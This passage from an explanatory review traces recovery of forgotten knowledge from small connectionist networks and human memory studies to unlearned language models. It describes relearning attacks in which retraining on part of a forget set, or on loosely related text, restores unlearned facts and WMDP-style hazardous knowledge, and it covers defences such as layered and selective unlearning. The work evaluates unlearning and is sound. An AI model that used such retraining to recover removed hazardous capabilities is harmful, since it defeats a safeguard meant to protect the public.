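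At various points during the restricted training, Luo and colleagues trained the network on the full grammar again and counted the steps until it used the dropped rules at nearly the normal rate. During the long period between the two kinds of forgetting, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. This advantage shrank as the restricted training continued. By the end, the network relearned only the highest-level rules faster than a new network learned them, and it relearned the others more slowly. The lowest-level rules never showed savings, because a new network learns them within a few steps, while the old one first has to undo their suppression. This part of the study used a single random seed.

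The slow loss appears to be a side effect of noise in training. Each training step moves a weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate η. After t steps, the weight has moved a distance proportional to η × t if the steps all push in the same direction, but only to η × √t if their directions are random, because random steps mostly cancel. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random movement. In the experiments, tripling the learning rate suppressed the dropped rules in the output about three times sooner, which matches a steady push, and destroyed the internal representations about nine times sooner, which matches random movement.

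Luo and colleagues suggest that unlearned language models that recover easily are in the period between the two kinds of forgetting. This is plausible, since unlearning usually stops soon after the output has changed. However, their experiments caused forgetting by narrowing the training data, not by using gradient ascent or RMU, which change the weights in other ways. The period can also be short. One model was trained on English and French, then on English alone. It recovered its French immediately if retraining began soon after it stopped producing French, but after about 100 steps of English, its ability to relearn French had dropped sharply.

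## Small networks recover items that were not retrained

Researchers can show that a model recovered an answer, rather than being taught it again, by retraining the model on only part of what it has forgotten and testing it on the rest. Hinton and Plaut (1987) did this with a small neural network in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, and the network's performance on the rest improved too.

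Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. Each hidden or output unit multiplies the signals that reach it by the weights on their connections, adds them up and passes on a value that depends on the total. The network learned 100 pairs, each matching a random input string of ten zeros and ones to a random output string of the same kind, so no pair could be predicted from the others. After 1,300 passes through the list, the network gave the correct output for every input.

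Hinton and Plaut then trained the network for 400 passes on five new random pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of the old list. Next they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs for 20 passes and tracked its errors on both halves of the list. In the early passes, the 50 pairs they had left out improved very nearly as much as the 50 they were retraining. The same happened when they retrained only 10 pairs and left out 90.

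They attribute this recovery to distributed representation, in which the same weights store all the pairs. Retraining on some of the old pairs therefore pushes those weights back towards the values that suited the whole list.

### Fast and slow weights

Unusually, every connection in the network had two weights, a slow one and a fast one, and the network used their sum. The slow weights held long-term knowledge. The fast weights changed more quickly but shrank by 1 percent after every update, so by the end of long training they were close to zero and all the knowledge was in the slow weights. During a brief retraining, the fast weights took on values that cancelled the damage to the old pairs. Once the fast weights decayed, the new pairs returned.

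Hinton and Plaut compare this recovery to correcting blurred photographs. Suppose a photographer takes one sharp photo of a computer screen, and then a colleague borrows the camera and changes the focus. The photographer could reset the focus, or could take a blurred photo of the same screen, work out what correction turns it into the sharp one, and apply that correction to every other blurred photo. The retrained pairs correspond to the photo that exists in both sharp and blurred versions.

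Recovery doesn't depend on the fast weights, which only make the repair temporary. Hinton and Plaut's analysis applies equally to a network with one ordinary weight per connection. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) later used decaying fast weights for a different purpose, to give a network a short-term memory of its recent internal states.

### The geometry with two weights

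Why should repairing one association help an unrelated one more often than it harms it? Hinton and Plaut answer with a network so small that its whole state fits on a map. It has two inputs, one output and no hidden units:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The two weights are the coordinates of a point. Suppose the network has to learn to output 3 for the input (1, 1), which is association A, and 1 for the input (1, 0), which is association B. The points that give the correct output for A lie on the line w₁ + w₂ = 3, and those that give the correct output for B lie on the line w₁ = 1. The lines cross at (1, 2), the only point where the network gives both correct outputs.

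Suppose forgetting moves the weights a fixed distance in a random direction, to a point on a circle around (1, 2). Retraining on B then moves them to the nearest point on B's line, which in this example resets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. If forgetting moved the weights to (2, 3), the network outputs 5 for A's input, an error of 2. Retraining on B moves the weights to (1, 3), where the output is 4 and the error on A is halved. If forgetting instead moved the weights to (2, 1), the errors in the two weights cancel and the output for A is still correct. Retraining on B then moves the weights to (1, 1), which raises the error on A from 0 to 1.

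Retraining on B reduces the error on A for about 65 percent of the possible directions of the push, and it halves the average squared error. It removes the error in w₁, which affects both associations, and this harms A only when the error in w₂ had been offsetting it. The benefit does not depend on how far the weights are pushed, provided that every direction is equally likely, although Hinton and Plaut first thought that the weights needed to start near the solution. However, the two lines must not be at right angles, a condition that Stone (2007) states explicitly in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, use separate weights, so retraining on one does nothing for the other.

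### How much one pair helps another

The same reasoning gives a number for larger networks. Suppose a network with n inputs, one output and no hidden units has learned its associations perfectly, and we then add independent random noise with variance σ² to each weight. If the inputs are zeros and ones, the error on an item is the sum of the noise on the weights whose inputs are 1. Item B's input has n_B ones, and n_AB of these are in positions where item A's input also has a one.

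A small training step of size η on item A changes the weights in proportion to A's error, and only where A's input is 1. It therefore changes B's output in proportion to A's error times n_AB. Whether this helps depends on whether A and B have errors of the same sign, which they tend to have because they share some noisy weights. The average product of their errors is σ² × n_AB. For a small step, this gives

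average improvement in B from training on A = 2ησ² × n_AB²

average improvement in B from training on B = 2ησ² × n_B²

With random zeros and ones, about half of the positions in B's input are ones, and about a quarter of all positions are ones in both inputs. The ratio of the two improvements is therefore

transfer = (n_AB / n_B)² = (0.25n / 0.5n)² = 0.25

Training on A therefore helps B a quarter as much as training on B itself would, whatever the number of inputs. Hinton and Plaut get the same figure from the angle between the two gradients, but they use training steps of fixed length, for which the figure is approximate.

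When Hinton and Plaut retrain 50 pairs, every left-out pair receives 50 of these indirect contributions. Every retrained pair receives its own full contribution and 49 indirect ones. The ratio of their improvements at the start is

50 × 0.25 / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 12.5 / 13.25 = 0.94

For 10 retrained pairs it is

10 × 0.25 / (1 + 9 × 0.25) = 2.5 / 3.25 = 0.77

The ratio falls to 0.25 with a single retrained pair. These ratios compare left-out pairs with retrained ones, so they don't show that left-out pairs improve more slowly when fewer pairs are retrained. At the same learning rate, left-out pairs improve only a fifth as much per pass with 10 retrained pairs as with 50 (2.5 against 12.5).

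Hinton and Plaut found that the calculation agreed well with simulations of networks without hidden units. It doesn't strictly cover their main experiment, in which the network had hidden units and they caused forgetting by teaching it five new pairs. Such training moves the weights in particular directions, whereas the calculation assumes random noise. The experiment still shows that recovery can occur in a network with hidden units when new learning causes the forgetting.

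### The part that all inputs share

Even random items show a transfer of 0.25 because each value in a string of zeros and ones is 0.5 plus or minus 0.5, so every string contains the same constant pattern of 0.5s. Noise in the weights changes the network's response to that pattern, which produces an error common to all the items. Retraining on any of them corrects part of that error.

Inputs that average zero have no such common part. If each value is −1 or +1, two random inputs agree at about half of their positions, so the agreements and disagreements nearly cancel. The difference between the two counts behaves like the distance covered in a random walk of n steps, whose average square is n. The transfer between two items is then n / n² = 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 positions and 0.001 with 1,000.

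Large networks can still show recovery, because they can also store more items. Retraining 50 items in a network with 100 inputs gives an initial ratio of 50 × 0.01 / (1 + 49 × 0.01) = 0.34. Retraining 500 items in a network with 1,000 inputs gives 0.33. For inputs without a common part, the ratio therefore depends on the number of retrained items relative to the size of the network. Retraining ten items in a network with 1,000 inputs would produce very little recovery.

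Hinton and Plaut also found that transfer weakens as retraining goes on. On the map with two weights, retraining squashes the circle of possible starting points into an ellipse, and less of the ellipse lies where further retraining would help the other association. With inputs of zeros and ones, transfer also weakens because gradient descent removes the large shared error first, leaving errors that are mostly specific to each item. A test that covers only the start of retraining can therefore overestimate how much will eventually return.

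### Recovery and generalization

Improvement on left-out items is not by itself evidence of memory. Someone who studies half of a French vocabulary list may do better on the other half because French words follow patterns, even if they have never seen those words before.

Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, distinguish recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalization, which doesn't. A network that never learned the items left out of retraining can show only generalization, so it serves as the control for this kind of test. Atkins and Murre found that networks with hidden units recovered left-out items even without generalization. They did not find this in networks without hidden units.

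They also tested Hinton and Plaut's explanation. They treated all the weights of a network as one long vector and measured how similar it became during retraining to the vector the network had after its original learning. When they varied the conditions of learning, the networks that recovered more also had weights that moved further back towards their old values. This is better evidence than error curves alone, because error on the left-out items could fall without the weights returning close to their earlier state. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) discusses these experiments alongside work on language models that regain lost abilities from a few old examples.

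### How much returns once relearning is complete

Hinton and Plaut calculated only what happens at the start of retraining. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove how much recovery to expect at the end, when the network has relearned the chosen items perfectly. "Free-lunch learning" is their name for recovery of unshown items. Their network has n weights leading to one output and no hidden units. (A network with several outputs works like several such networks side by side, so n is the number of weights per output unit.) It learns n₁ + n₂ associations, a random push displaces its weights, and it then relearns only n₂ of the associations. On average, the share of the squared error that disappears from the other n₁ items is

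n₂ / n

A random change to a network's n weights spreads the damage evenly over all n dimensions of weight space. Relearning n₂ items corrects the weights in n₂ independent directions, and gradient descent leaves the other directions unchanged, so relearning removes a fraction n₂/n of the squared damage. An item with a random input is equally sensitive to damage in every direction, so on average its squared error falls by the same fraction.

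Stone and Jupp give the example of a network that has learned 100 associations and relearns 90 of them. If the network has 100 weights, relearning is expected to remove 90/100 = 0.90 of the error on the ten left-out associations. If it has 1,000 weights, the expected share is only 90/1,000 = 0.09, because the network has been damaged in 1,000 directions and relearning 90 associations repairs only 90 of them. Stone and Jupp conclude that removing unused connections would increase recovery, and suggest that the brain's pruning of inactive synapses might have this benefit. By this formula, recovery would be negligible in a language model with billions of weights and a few hundred relearned facts, but such a model breaks several of the formula's assumptions.

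In a single network, the chance that relearning helps the left-out items is always above one half. Averaged over random associations, it is 0.68 in a network with two weights. When the associations fill the network's capacity and half of them are relearned, Stone and Jupp's lower bound on this chance is about 0.90 for 100 weights and 0.99 for 1,000. The average share is one half in all three cases, but the share varies less around that average in larger networks.

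They also prove that if the network learns n₂ new associations after forgetting, the expected improvement on the left-out items is no greater than after relearning n₂ old ones. Experiments with people can therefore use learning new associations as a control, since general practice at the task should help in either case.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the network is linear.
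- The network has at least as many weights per output as associations to learn (n₁ + n₂ ≤ n).
- The push is equally likely to go in any direction, whatever the network has learned.
- The inputs are random and have no preferred direction.

When inputs have a part in common, as Hinton and Plaut's inputs of zeros and ones do, recovery should exceed n₂/n, because relearning a few items corrects most of the error that all the items share.

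Limiting the number of associations to no more than the number of weights makes it possible to distinguish recovery from generalization. If a network with two weights learns 50 examples of a simple rule, it will also get 50 unseen examples right, because the first 50 determine both weights. Under the limit, learning one set leaves the network's answers to the other set mostly undetermined, so any systematic benefit from relearning has to come from what the weights already held. Stone and Jupp see a similar point implicit in Atkins and Murre's results. This may explain why Atkins and Murre did not find recovery without generalization in networks without hidden units.

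### When relearning harms the rest

Stone and Jupp describe recovery as a necessary consequence of distributed representation, but a result they proved a year later considerably limits this claim. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) uses the same linear network and procedure but changes how the network forgets. Every weight shrinks towards zero by the same factor r instead of shifting randomly. Relearning some of the associations then makes the others worse on average.

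If r is 0.8, all the network's answers shrink to 80 percent of their correct values. When part of the list is retrained, the weight change that restores the missing 20 percent for those items is exactly a fifth of what a blank network would have learned from them. That change does not depend on the left-out items, so it adds unrelated amounts to their answers and raises their average squared error.

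In simulations, Stone and Jupp had a network with 100 weights relearn 50 of its 100 associations, and averaged 100 runs for each amount of shrinkage. Before relearning, the average squared error per item was (1 − r)². Relearning half of the list raised the error on each left-out item by about the same amount, roughly doubling it. With r at 0.8, the error rose from about 0.04 to 0.08. An increase in error also becomes more certain as the network grows, if the numbers of relearned and left-out items grow with it.

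Random drift damages weights that several items share, so items with similar inputs end up with similar errors. Retraining can correct these errors together. After shrinkage, the error on each item is a fixed fraction of that item's correct answer. If the correct answers are unrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative, the errors are too, and correcting one item gives no useful information about the others.

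A network's failure to recover items left out of retraining is poor evidence that it has lost them, though recovery can be good evidence that a memory survived. After its weights are shrunk to 80 percent of their original values, the network still holds everything it learned, and multiplying every weight by 1.25 would restore all the answers exactly. Yet retraining on half of the items fails to restore the other half.

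Stone and Jupp wanted to know whether people forget because the connections between neurons weaken or because random changes accumulate in them (drift), which nobody knew. They suggest that evolution may have favored drift because it lets relearning spread, although it also tends to enlarge the connections and so uses more energy. Neither theorem gives a direct prediction for language models, because gradient ascent and RMU compute their weight changes from the forget set, so the changes are neither random nor a uniform shrinkage.

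### Tests of recovery in people

In 1987, Hinton and Plaut knew of no well-controlled study of recovery in people. They predicted that if someone learns two unrelated sets of associations at the same time, and the brain uses the same units for both, relearning one set should substantially improve the other. They saw two difficulties. With enough practice, networks tend to use separate units for unrelated items, which would reduce the overlap. Even if the memories that were not relearned became stronger, the relearned answers might come to mind first and hide the improvement.

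In a 2001 study by Stone, Hunkin and Hornby, participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the positions, and their memory for the others improved. According to Stone and Jupp, people recovered less in a control condition in which they learned new associations instead. This makes general practice an unlikely explanation, but it may not rule out elimination, because participants who relearn where some letters are also learn which keys the remaining letters cannot occupy.

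Stone and Jupp also cite two studies of treatment for surface dyslexia, a reading disorder, as evidence of recovery. But written words share spelling patterns, so generalization is harder to rule out than with random pairs.

*What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?* (Atkins, 2001) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared two classes of memory model. Optimization models, such as Hinton and Plaut's network, adjust their weights to perform well on a whole set of items, and predict that relearning part of the set helps the rest. Additive models store each item separately by adding it to what is already in memory. Atkins tested four additive models, a simple network and three established models of human memory, and found that they predict relearning part of the set harms the rest. His own study with people broadly supported the additive models.

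Stone and Jupp suggest that the conflict may come from differences in materials and procedures, since some studies measure recall and others recognition. They also concede that their network has no obvious counterpart to one finding in people. In an experiment on rows of words, seeing some of the words helped people recall the rest better when the words they saw were in their original positions than when they were elsewhere. The keyboard task also depends on positions, so its result may involve something the theorems leave out.

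### Reminders that impair recall and reminders that restore it

A much larger body of research covers part-set cueing, in which people see some of the items from a list while they try to recall the others. These cues often reduce recall. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews three explanations. The cue words may keep coming to mind and block the others, silently retrieving them may inhibit the others, or they may disrupt the order in which a person had planned to recall the list.

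These explanations all concern retrieval at the test, so the effect does not show that relearning damages stored memories. In *The Two Faces of Selective Memory Retrieval*, Bäuml and Dobler compared relearning with recall and found that only recall harmed memory for other items, though both could improve it.

The benefit appears when people have lost touch with the circumstances in which they learned the list. Bäuml and Schlichting (2014), in *Memory retrieval as a self-propagating process*, had students study 15 unrelated nouns and then tested them on five, either with or without the other ten in view. Some students took the test four minutes later in the same room. Others took it after 48 hours, in a different room and with a different experimenter. Bäuml and Samenieh (2012), in *Influences of Part-List Cuing on Different Forms of Episodic Forgetting*, used similar lists but caused forgetting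 in other ways. They told people to forget the list, had them imagine their parents' house before studying another list, or had them study two other lists first. The percentages of the five nouns that people recalled were as follows:

| Condition | Without cues | With cues |
|---|---|---|
| Tested after 4 minutes, same room | 59.2 | 40.8 |
| Tested after 48 hours, different room | 22.5 | 38.3 |
| Told to keep remembering the list | 42.8 | 25.6 |
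| Told to forget the list | 21.1 | 30.6 |
| Counted backwards before another list | 46.7 | 30.0 |
| Imagined their parents' house before another list | 19.2 | 34.2 |
| Studied no earlier lists | 53.9 | 38.3 |
| Studied two earlier lists | 38.3 | 27.8 |

Cues therefore helped after a long delay, an instruction to forget and a change of mental context, but not after people had studied two earlier lists. Bäuml and Samenieh argue that in the first three cases, people had lost access to the circumstances in which they learned the words. Seeing some of the words restored that access, which helped people recall the rest. In their view, studying earlier lists leaves that access intact but makes it harder to tell which words belong to the latest list.

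Bäuml and Schlichting ran a further experiment that resembles Stone and Jupp's control with new associations. After 48 hours, students who first recalled other words from the list then recalled 41.3 percent of the five target nouns, against 21.3 percent for students who went straight to the test. Students who first came up with words that had not been on the list recalled 22.5 percent, so producing words in general barely helped. The benefit also appeared with a text students had read. After 48 hours, they answered 37.5 percent of the target questions if they first saw other sentences from the text with the answers filled in, and 26.4 percent if they did not.

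Restudying is closer to what Hinton and Plaut did with their network. In *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information*, restudying some items after a delay raised recall of the others to the level found directly after the original study. People then forgot those other items at the same rate as the first time, so the improvement was more than a brief effect of the reminder. *The critical importance of timing of retrieval practice* found that the effect of recalling some items changed from harming recall of the others to helping it within twenty minutes of learning, and that recalling some items still helped when people waited a week to do it.

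People therefore do recover unshown items, under conditions that researchers can now specify fairly well. It is less clear whether they do so for Hinton and Plaut's reason. In their network, forgetting moves the weights and relearning moves them back. On Bäuml and Samenieh's account, the memories of the remaining words may stay intact throughout, and the reminder only restores access to them. They cite one finding that favors this account, at least for forgetting caused by an instruction or a change of mental context. Sahakyan and Kelley asked people to picture the surroundings in which they had learned a list, and this reduced their forgetting even though they had not seen or relearned any of the words.

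## Unlearned language models recover facts they were not shown

Deeb and Roger ran an experiment similar to Hinton and Plaut's on Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, to test whether unlearning erases dangerous knowledge or only suppresses it.

### Retraining on T and testing on V

Deeb and Roger randomly split the forget set into two parts, T and V. They unlearn both parts, retrain the model on T alone and test it on V. Suppose T contains the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and V contains the fact that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Nobody can work out the second date from the first. If retraining on T brings back the facts in V, the retraining cannot have taught the model those facts, so they must already have been in its weights.

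Because the facts are independent, experimenters can also retrain on hundreds of them, whereas a test with related facts has to stay small to keep hints from leaking into it. Retraining on T should help the model recover V only if unlearning hid T and V in the same way, so that undoing the change for T also undoes it for V.

### The facts and the unlearning methods

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

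- Years contains major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects into ten groups with little in common, and used four groups as T, one as V and the other five as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped comes from WMDP, a set of questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge. The original has 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger removed those that test a skill and those too similar to another question, which left 785. Their filter was so strict that most of the questions it removed were probably harmless duplicates in appearance only.
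- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. No model can know these from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning.

In each case, T had 628 facts and V had 157. The model unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but retraining and testing used four-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact and not just one way of asking about it.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, which uses ordinary gradient descent on false statements. For the question about Juan Carlos, the model would train on sentences saying he became king in 1971, 1973 or 1978, the three wrong choices. For the main results, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5 percent.

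### How much came back

Their measure is the

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise the score of a model that has forgotten nothing. For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method.

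This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that only guesses still gets 25 percent right. If the original model scores 65 percent, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of 57.2 percent, so (57.2 − 25) / (65 − 25), or about 80 percent, of the above-chance accuracy returned. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. Neither guessing nor the margin of error changes the conclusion that most of the facts were still in the weights.

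Deeb and Roger also tested whether the methods would have removed more if they had not had to protect the model's other knowledge. They made RMU stronger on the Years facts until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 percent, but retraining still brought accuracy on the forgotten dates back to a high level. They also retrained a version of another open model, Zephyr 7B, that RMU's developers had unlearned, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

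### Facts taught by fine-tuning

Because the birthdays are invented, Deeb and Roger could run a control that isn't possible with pretrained facts. They took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2 percent, so learning some birthdays gives almost no help with others.

After unlearning with RMU, retraining brought back most of the birthdays in V. After unlearning with gradient difference or random wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. The original model had learned the birthdays almost perfectly, so a recovery rate of 35 percent means an accuracy of about 35 percent, close to that of the never-taught model. By this test, these two methods left little or nothing to recover.

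Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which unlearning can reverse. If so, tests on freshly taught facts overstate how well unlearning works. TOFU, for example, uses fine-tuning to teach a model facts about fictional authors, and a method that removes those facts might only hide facts the model learned in pretraining. Researchers face an awkward choice, because testing on freshly taught facts lets them compare the unlearned model with one that never learned those facts, but developers want to remove facts learned in pretraining.

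The birthday result is also sensitive to small errors in the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning. Deeb and Roger noticed the error when a reviewer asked about duplicates, and the result changed once they replaced the duplicates.

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test with the same four kinds of facts on Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, with mixed results. On Zephyr, gradient difference lowered accuracy on the birthdays from 96.1 to 32.5 percent, and retraining raised it only to 46.5. On Llama, however, plain gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 23.5 percent, and retraining raised it to 87.2. Gradient difference and random wrong answers had left Llama's accuracy above 60 percent, so those runs are a poor test of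 recovery. Freshly taught facts are easier to remove in some cases, but how the model learned a fact does not determine whether it will return.

### Testing on knowledge that is certainly there

A low recovery rate could also mean that retraining on T is a poor way to find hidden facts. For instance, it might work when a model has learned to withhold all birthdays but fail when it has learned to withhold only particular people's birthdays. Deeb and Roger tested this by building a model of the second kind.

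The researchers taught Llama the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 percent right. They then froze that half and ran gradient difference on the second half, so the unlearning could not change the weights that stored the facts. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to treat people individually. After many attempts, they got a model that correctly answered 35 percent of the birthdays it was supposed to forget and 82 percent of those it was supposed to keep.

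Retraining on T quickly raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten birthdays in V to 83 percent, about the same as its accuracy on the birthdays it had kept. Retraining can therefore expose facts that a model hides person by person, at least in this artificial case. But Deeb and Roger expect retraining to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model.

### Unlearning in layers

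Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, tried to create such a separation deliberately. They suspect that ordinary unlearning adds a single "inhibitor" that suppresses the whole forget set, so retraining on any part of the set removes the inhibitor and the model recovers the rest. Several inhibitors covering different parts of the set should be harder to remove.

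Their procedure divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. With three parts, A, B and C, the stages are:

1. Unlearn A, and train the model to keep B, C and the retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B, and train the model to keep C and the retain set.
3. Unlearn A, B and C, and train the model to keep the retain set.

In the first stage, the model still has to answer questions about B and C, so it needs an inhibitor that affects only A. Retraining on C later removes the inhibitor from the third stage but should leave A suppressed. Retraining on A removes all the inhibitors that affect A, including any that also cover B and C. Unlearning in stages should therefore protect A when the model is retrained on C, but give B and C little protection when it is retrained on A.

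A small classifier that sorts points on a plane showed this pattern. After it was retrained on group B, its accuracy on group A reached 93 percent with ordinary unlearning but only 30 percent with layered unlearning. Layering did not help when the classifier was retrained on group A, since accuracy on group B reached 93 percent without layering and 96 percent with it. Recovery was weaker when the groups occupied separate regions of the plane, as one would expect if recovery depends on shared weights. In a one-layer language model with only three possible tokens, layering reduced recovery in both directions.

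Qian and colleagues then applied layering to Zephyr 7B and the WMDP questions. They retrained each model on one part of the forget set, either with multiple-choice questions or with plain text about the same material, and tested it on the other parts. The accuracies for RMU, in percent, were as follows:

| Retrained on | Tested on | Questions: ordinary | Questions: layered | Plain text: ordinary | Plain text: layered |
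|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |

Layering protects A well against retraining on C but makes C slightly easier to recover. Averaged over all six rows, it lowers accuracy from 42.5 to 38.5 percent after retraining on questions, but only from 47.3 to 46.5 percent after retraining on plain text. The benefit is larger on the Years facts, where accuracy falls from 55.5 to 43.3 percent with questions and from 58.0 to 42.7 percent with plain text. Layering also helps SimNPO, a variant of NPO, on the WMDP questions, where it lowers average accuracy from about 51 to 42 percent with either kind of retraining and protects the parts more evenly.

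These results also show that a recovery test can miss knowledge. After layered RMU, retraining on C with questions left accuracy on A at 26 percent, which is what guessing would give. Retraining on C with plain text raised accuracy on A to 36 percent, and retraining on both B and C with plain text raised it to 47 percent. Someone who ran only the first test might therefore have wrongly concluded that A was gone. The same problem arose with Stone and Jupp's shrunken network.

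The order of the stages creates another weakness, because the protection depends on which parts the person retraining the model has. Qian and colleagues always retrained on whole parts. Someone with a random sample of the forgotten facts, like Deeb and Roger's T, would have some from A, and retraining on those should remove the earliest inhibitor along with the rest. Layering is also resource-intensive and needs careful tuning at every stage. The model has to distinguish every pair of parts, which means 3 pairs for three parts but 45 for ten.

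### Results on newer methods

The 88 percent applies to the methods that Deeb and Roger tested in 2024. Researchers have since repeated their experiment with those methods and newer ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, again with 80 percent of the facts in T and 20 percent in V. The table lists its results on the Years facts alongside those that Guo and colleagues obtained on Llama 3 8B. Xiao and colleagues report the average probability the model assigns to the right choice rather than the share of correct answers, so only figures from the same experiment are directly comparable.

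| Experiment | Unlearning method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Gradient difference | 63.2 | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | RMU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | Random wrong answers | 63.2 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Their new method | 63.2 | 25.9 | 36.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | NPO | 68.4 | 27.9 | 63.4 |
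| Xiao and colleagues | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Their new method with two others | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Across all the pretrained facts in both experiments, retraining returned models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference, RMU, random wrong answers or NPO to between 71 and 108 percent of the original model's accuracy. Some retrained models scored higher than the original, which illustrates why Deeb and Roger gave the original the same retraining before comparing. Their ratio is therefore slightly different, but these results agree with their finding that most of the knowledge survives these methods.

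The new methods resist retraining much better. Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning changes a few layers so that they cover up knowledge stored in others. They put blocks of layers from the unlearned model into the original model, which lacks the covering layers, and continue the unlearning there. Xiao and colleagues try to confine the unlearning to features of the model's internal activity that few texts share. After retraining, a model unlearned with their best combination answered 31.6 percent of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and 26.4 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 57.6 and 64.0 percent for the original model.

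Xiao and colleagues built on a method from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025). Sondej and Yang think Deeb and Roger found so much recovery because they allowed too much damage to the model's general abilities. Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and retrained the model after each run. Retraining restored accuracy at most to its level when the loss on retained text first rose by 0.1 percent, so it could reverse only the drops in accuracy that came after that point. On this account, much of what looks like forgetting is damage to general knowledge that T and V both depend on, and retraining on T repairs that damage.

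The success of selective methods also helps to show whether Deeb and Roger's retraining recovered the facts in V or taught them anew. They could not test this directly because every version of Llama has learned the major events of the twentieth century. But if retraining on T taught the model about V, it should also have raised accuracy on V substantially after selective unlearning. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by 5 points after selective unlearning, compared with 31 points after RMU. The selectively unlearned model had not become unable to learn, since it still scored 63.8 percent on MMLU, against 65.1 for the original. This suggests that new teaching accounts for only a few points of the recovery, although a model that once learned the facts is not a true control.

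Hazardous-knowledge questions leave more room for guessing. Sondej and Yang found that retraining raised accuracy on 21 WMDP cybersecurity questions and not on 7 others. The right answer was the longest choice in 52 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second. These samples are small, but a model might have learned from T that long, specific answers tend to be correct. Recovery between different subjects is harder to explain this way. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that retraining on forgotten material from either biology or cybersecurity restored knowledge of the other. Shared test-taking clues could still contribute, but facts about one subject reveal very little about the other.

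A test can leave the answers out of the retraining material and still be less strict than Deeb and Roger's. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs about 18 forgotten concepts, without direct answers to the test questions, and treated any improvement as evidence of suppression. But a paragraph can still give hints about a related question, so some of the improvement could be new learning.

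Xiao and colleagues also tested their selective approach on Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. Retraining again recovered little, although Qwen's accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 29.0 to 36.4 percent. All the models in these repetitions of Deeb and Roger's split have 7 to 9 billion weights, so the results do not show how much a far larger model would recover.

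## Training on loosely related material can restore unlearned knowledge

Deeb and Roger took their retraining facts from the forget set, so the model had unlearned T and V together and in the same way. A developer who releases an unlearned model can keep the forget set private, but can't stop people from training the model on other text. How well the unlearning holds up therefore depends partly on how closely the retraining text has to resemble what the model lost.

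### Learning an unrelated task

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, argued that learning something new can restore forgotten knowledge even when the two are unrelated. The title refers to a student who has forgotten some French and does better in the exam after briefly learning to unicycle. Harvey and Stone warn readers not to take this example literally, since it assumes that both skills use the same connections in the brain.

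In their argument, a network's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight. At point A, the network performs task A perfectly. Forgetting moves the weights a distance r in a random direction, to point B. As the network then starts to learn an unrelated task, its weights move straight from B towards that task's solution, point C, which is a distance d from A. This first brings the weights closer to A, unless B already lies far enough towards C. In two dimensions it often does, so if d is ten times r, the weights first get closer to A in only about 53 percent of cases. In a space with many dimensions, however, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so B seldom lies far enough towards C. With 1,000 weights and the same ratio of d to r, the weights first get closer to A in about 99.9 percent of cases.

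The same geometry shows that the benefit is small. When the directions from A to B and from A to C are at right angles, and the weights have covered a fraction t of the way from B to C,

squared distance from A = (1 − t)² × r² + t² × d²

The first term is the old damage, which shrinks, and the second is the new damage, which grows. If d is ten times r, the squared distance falls by at most 1 percent and returns to its starting value once the weights have moved 2 percent of the way to C.

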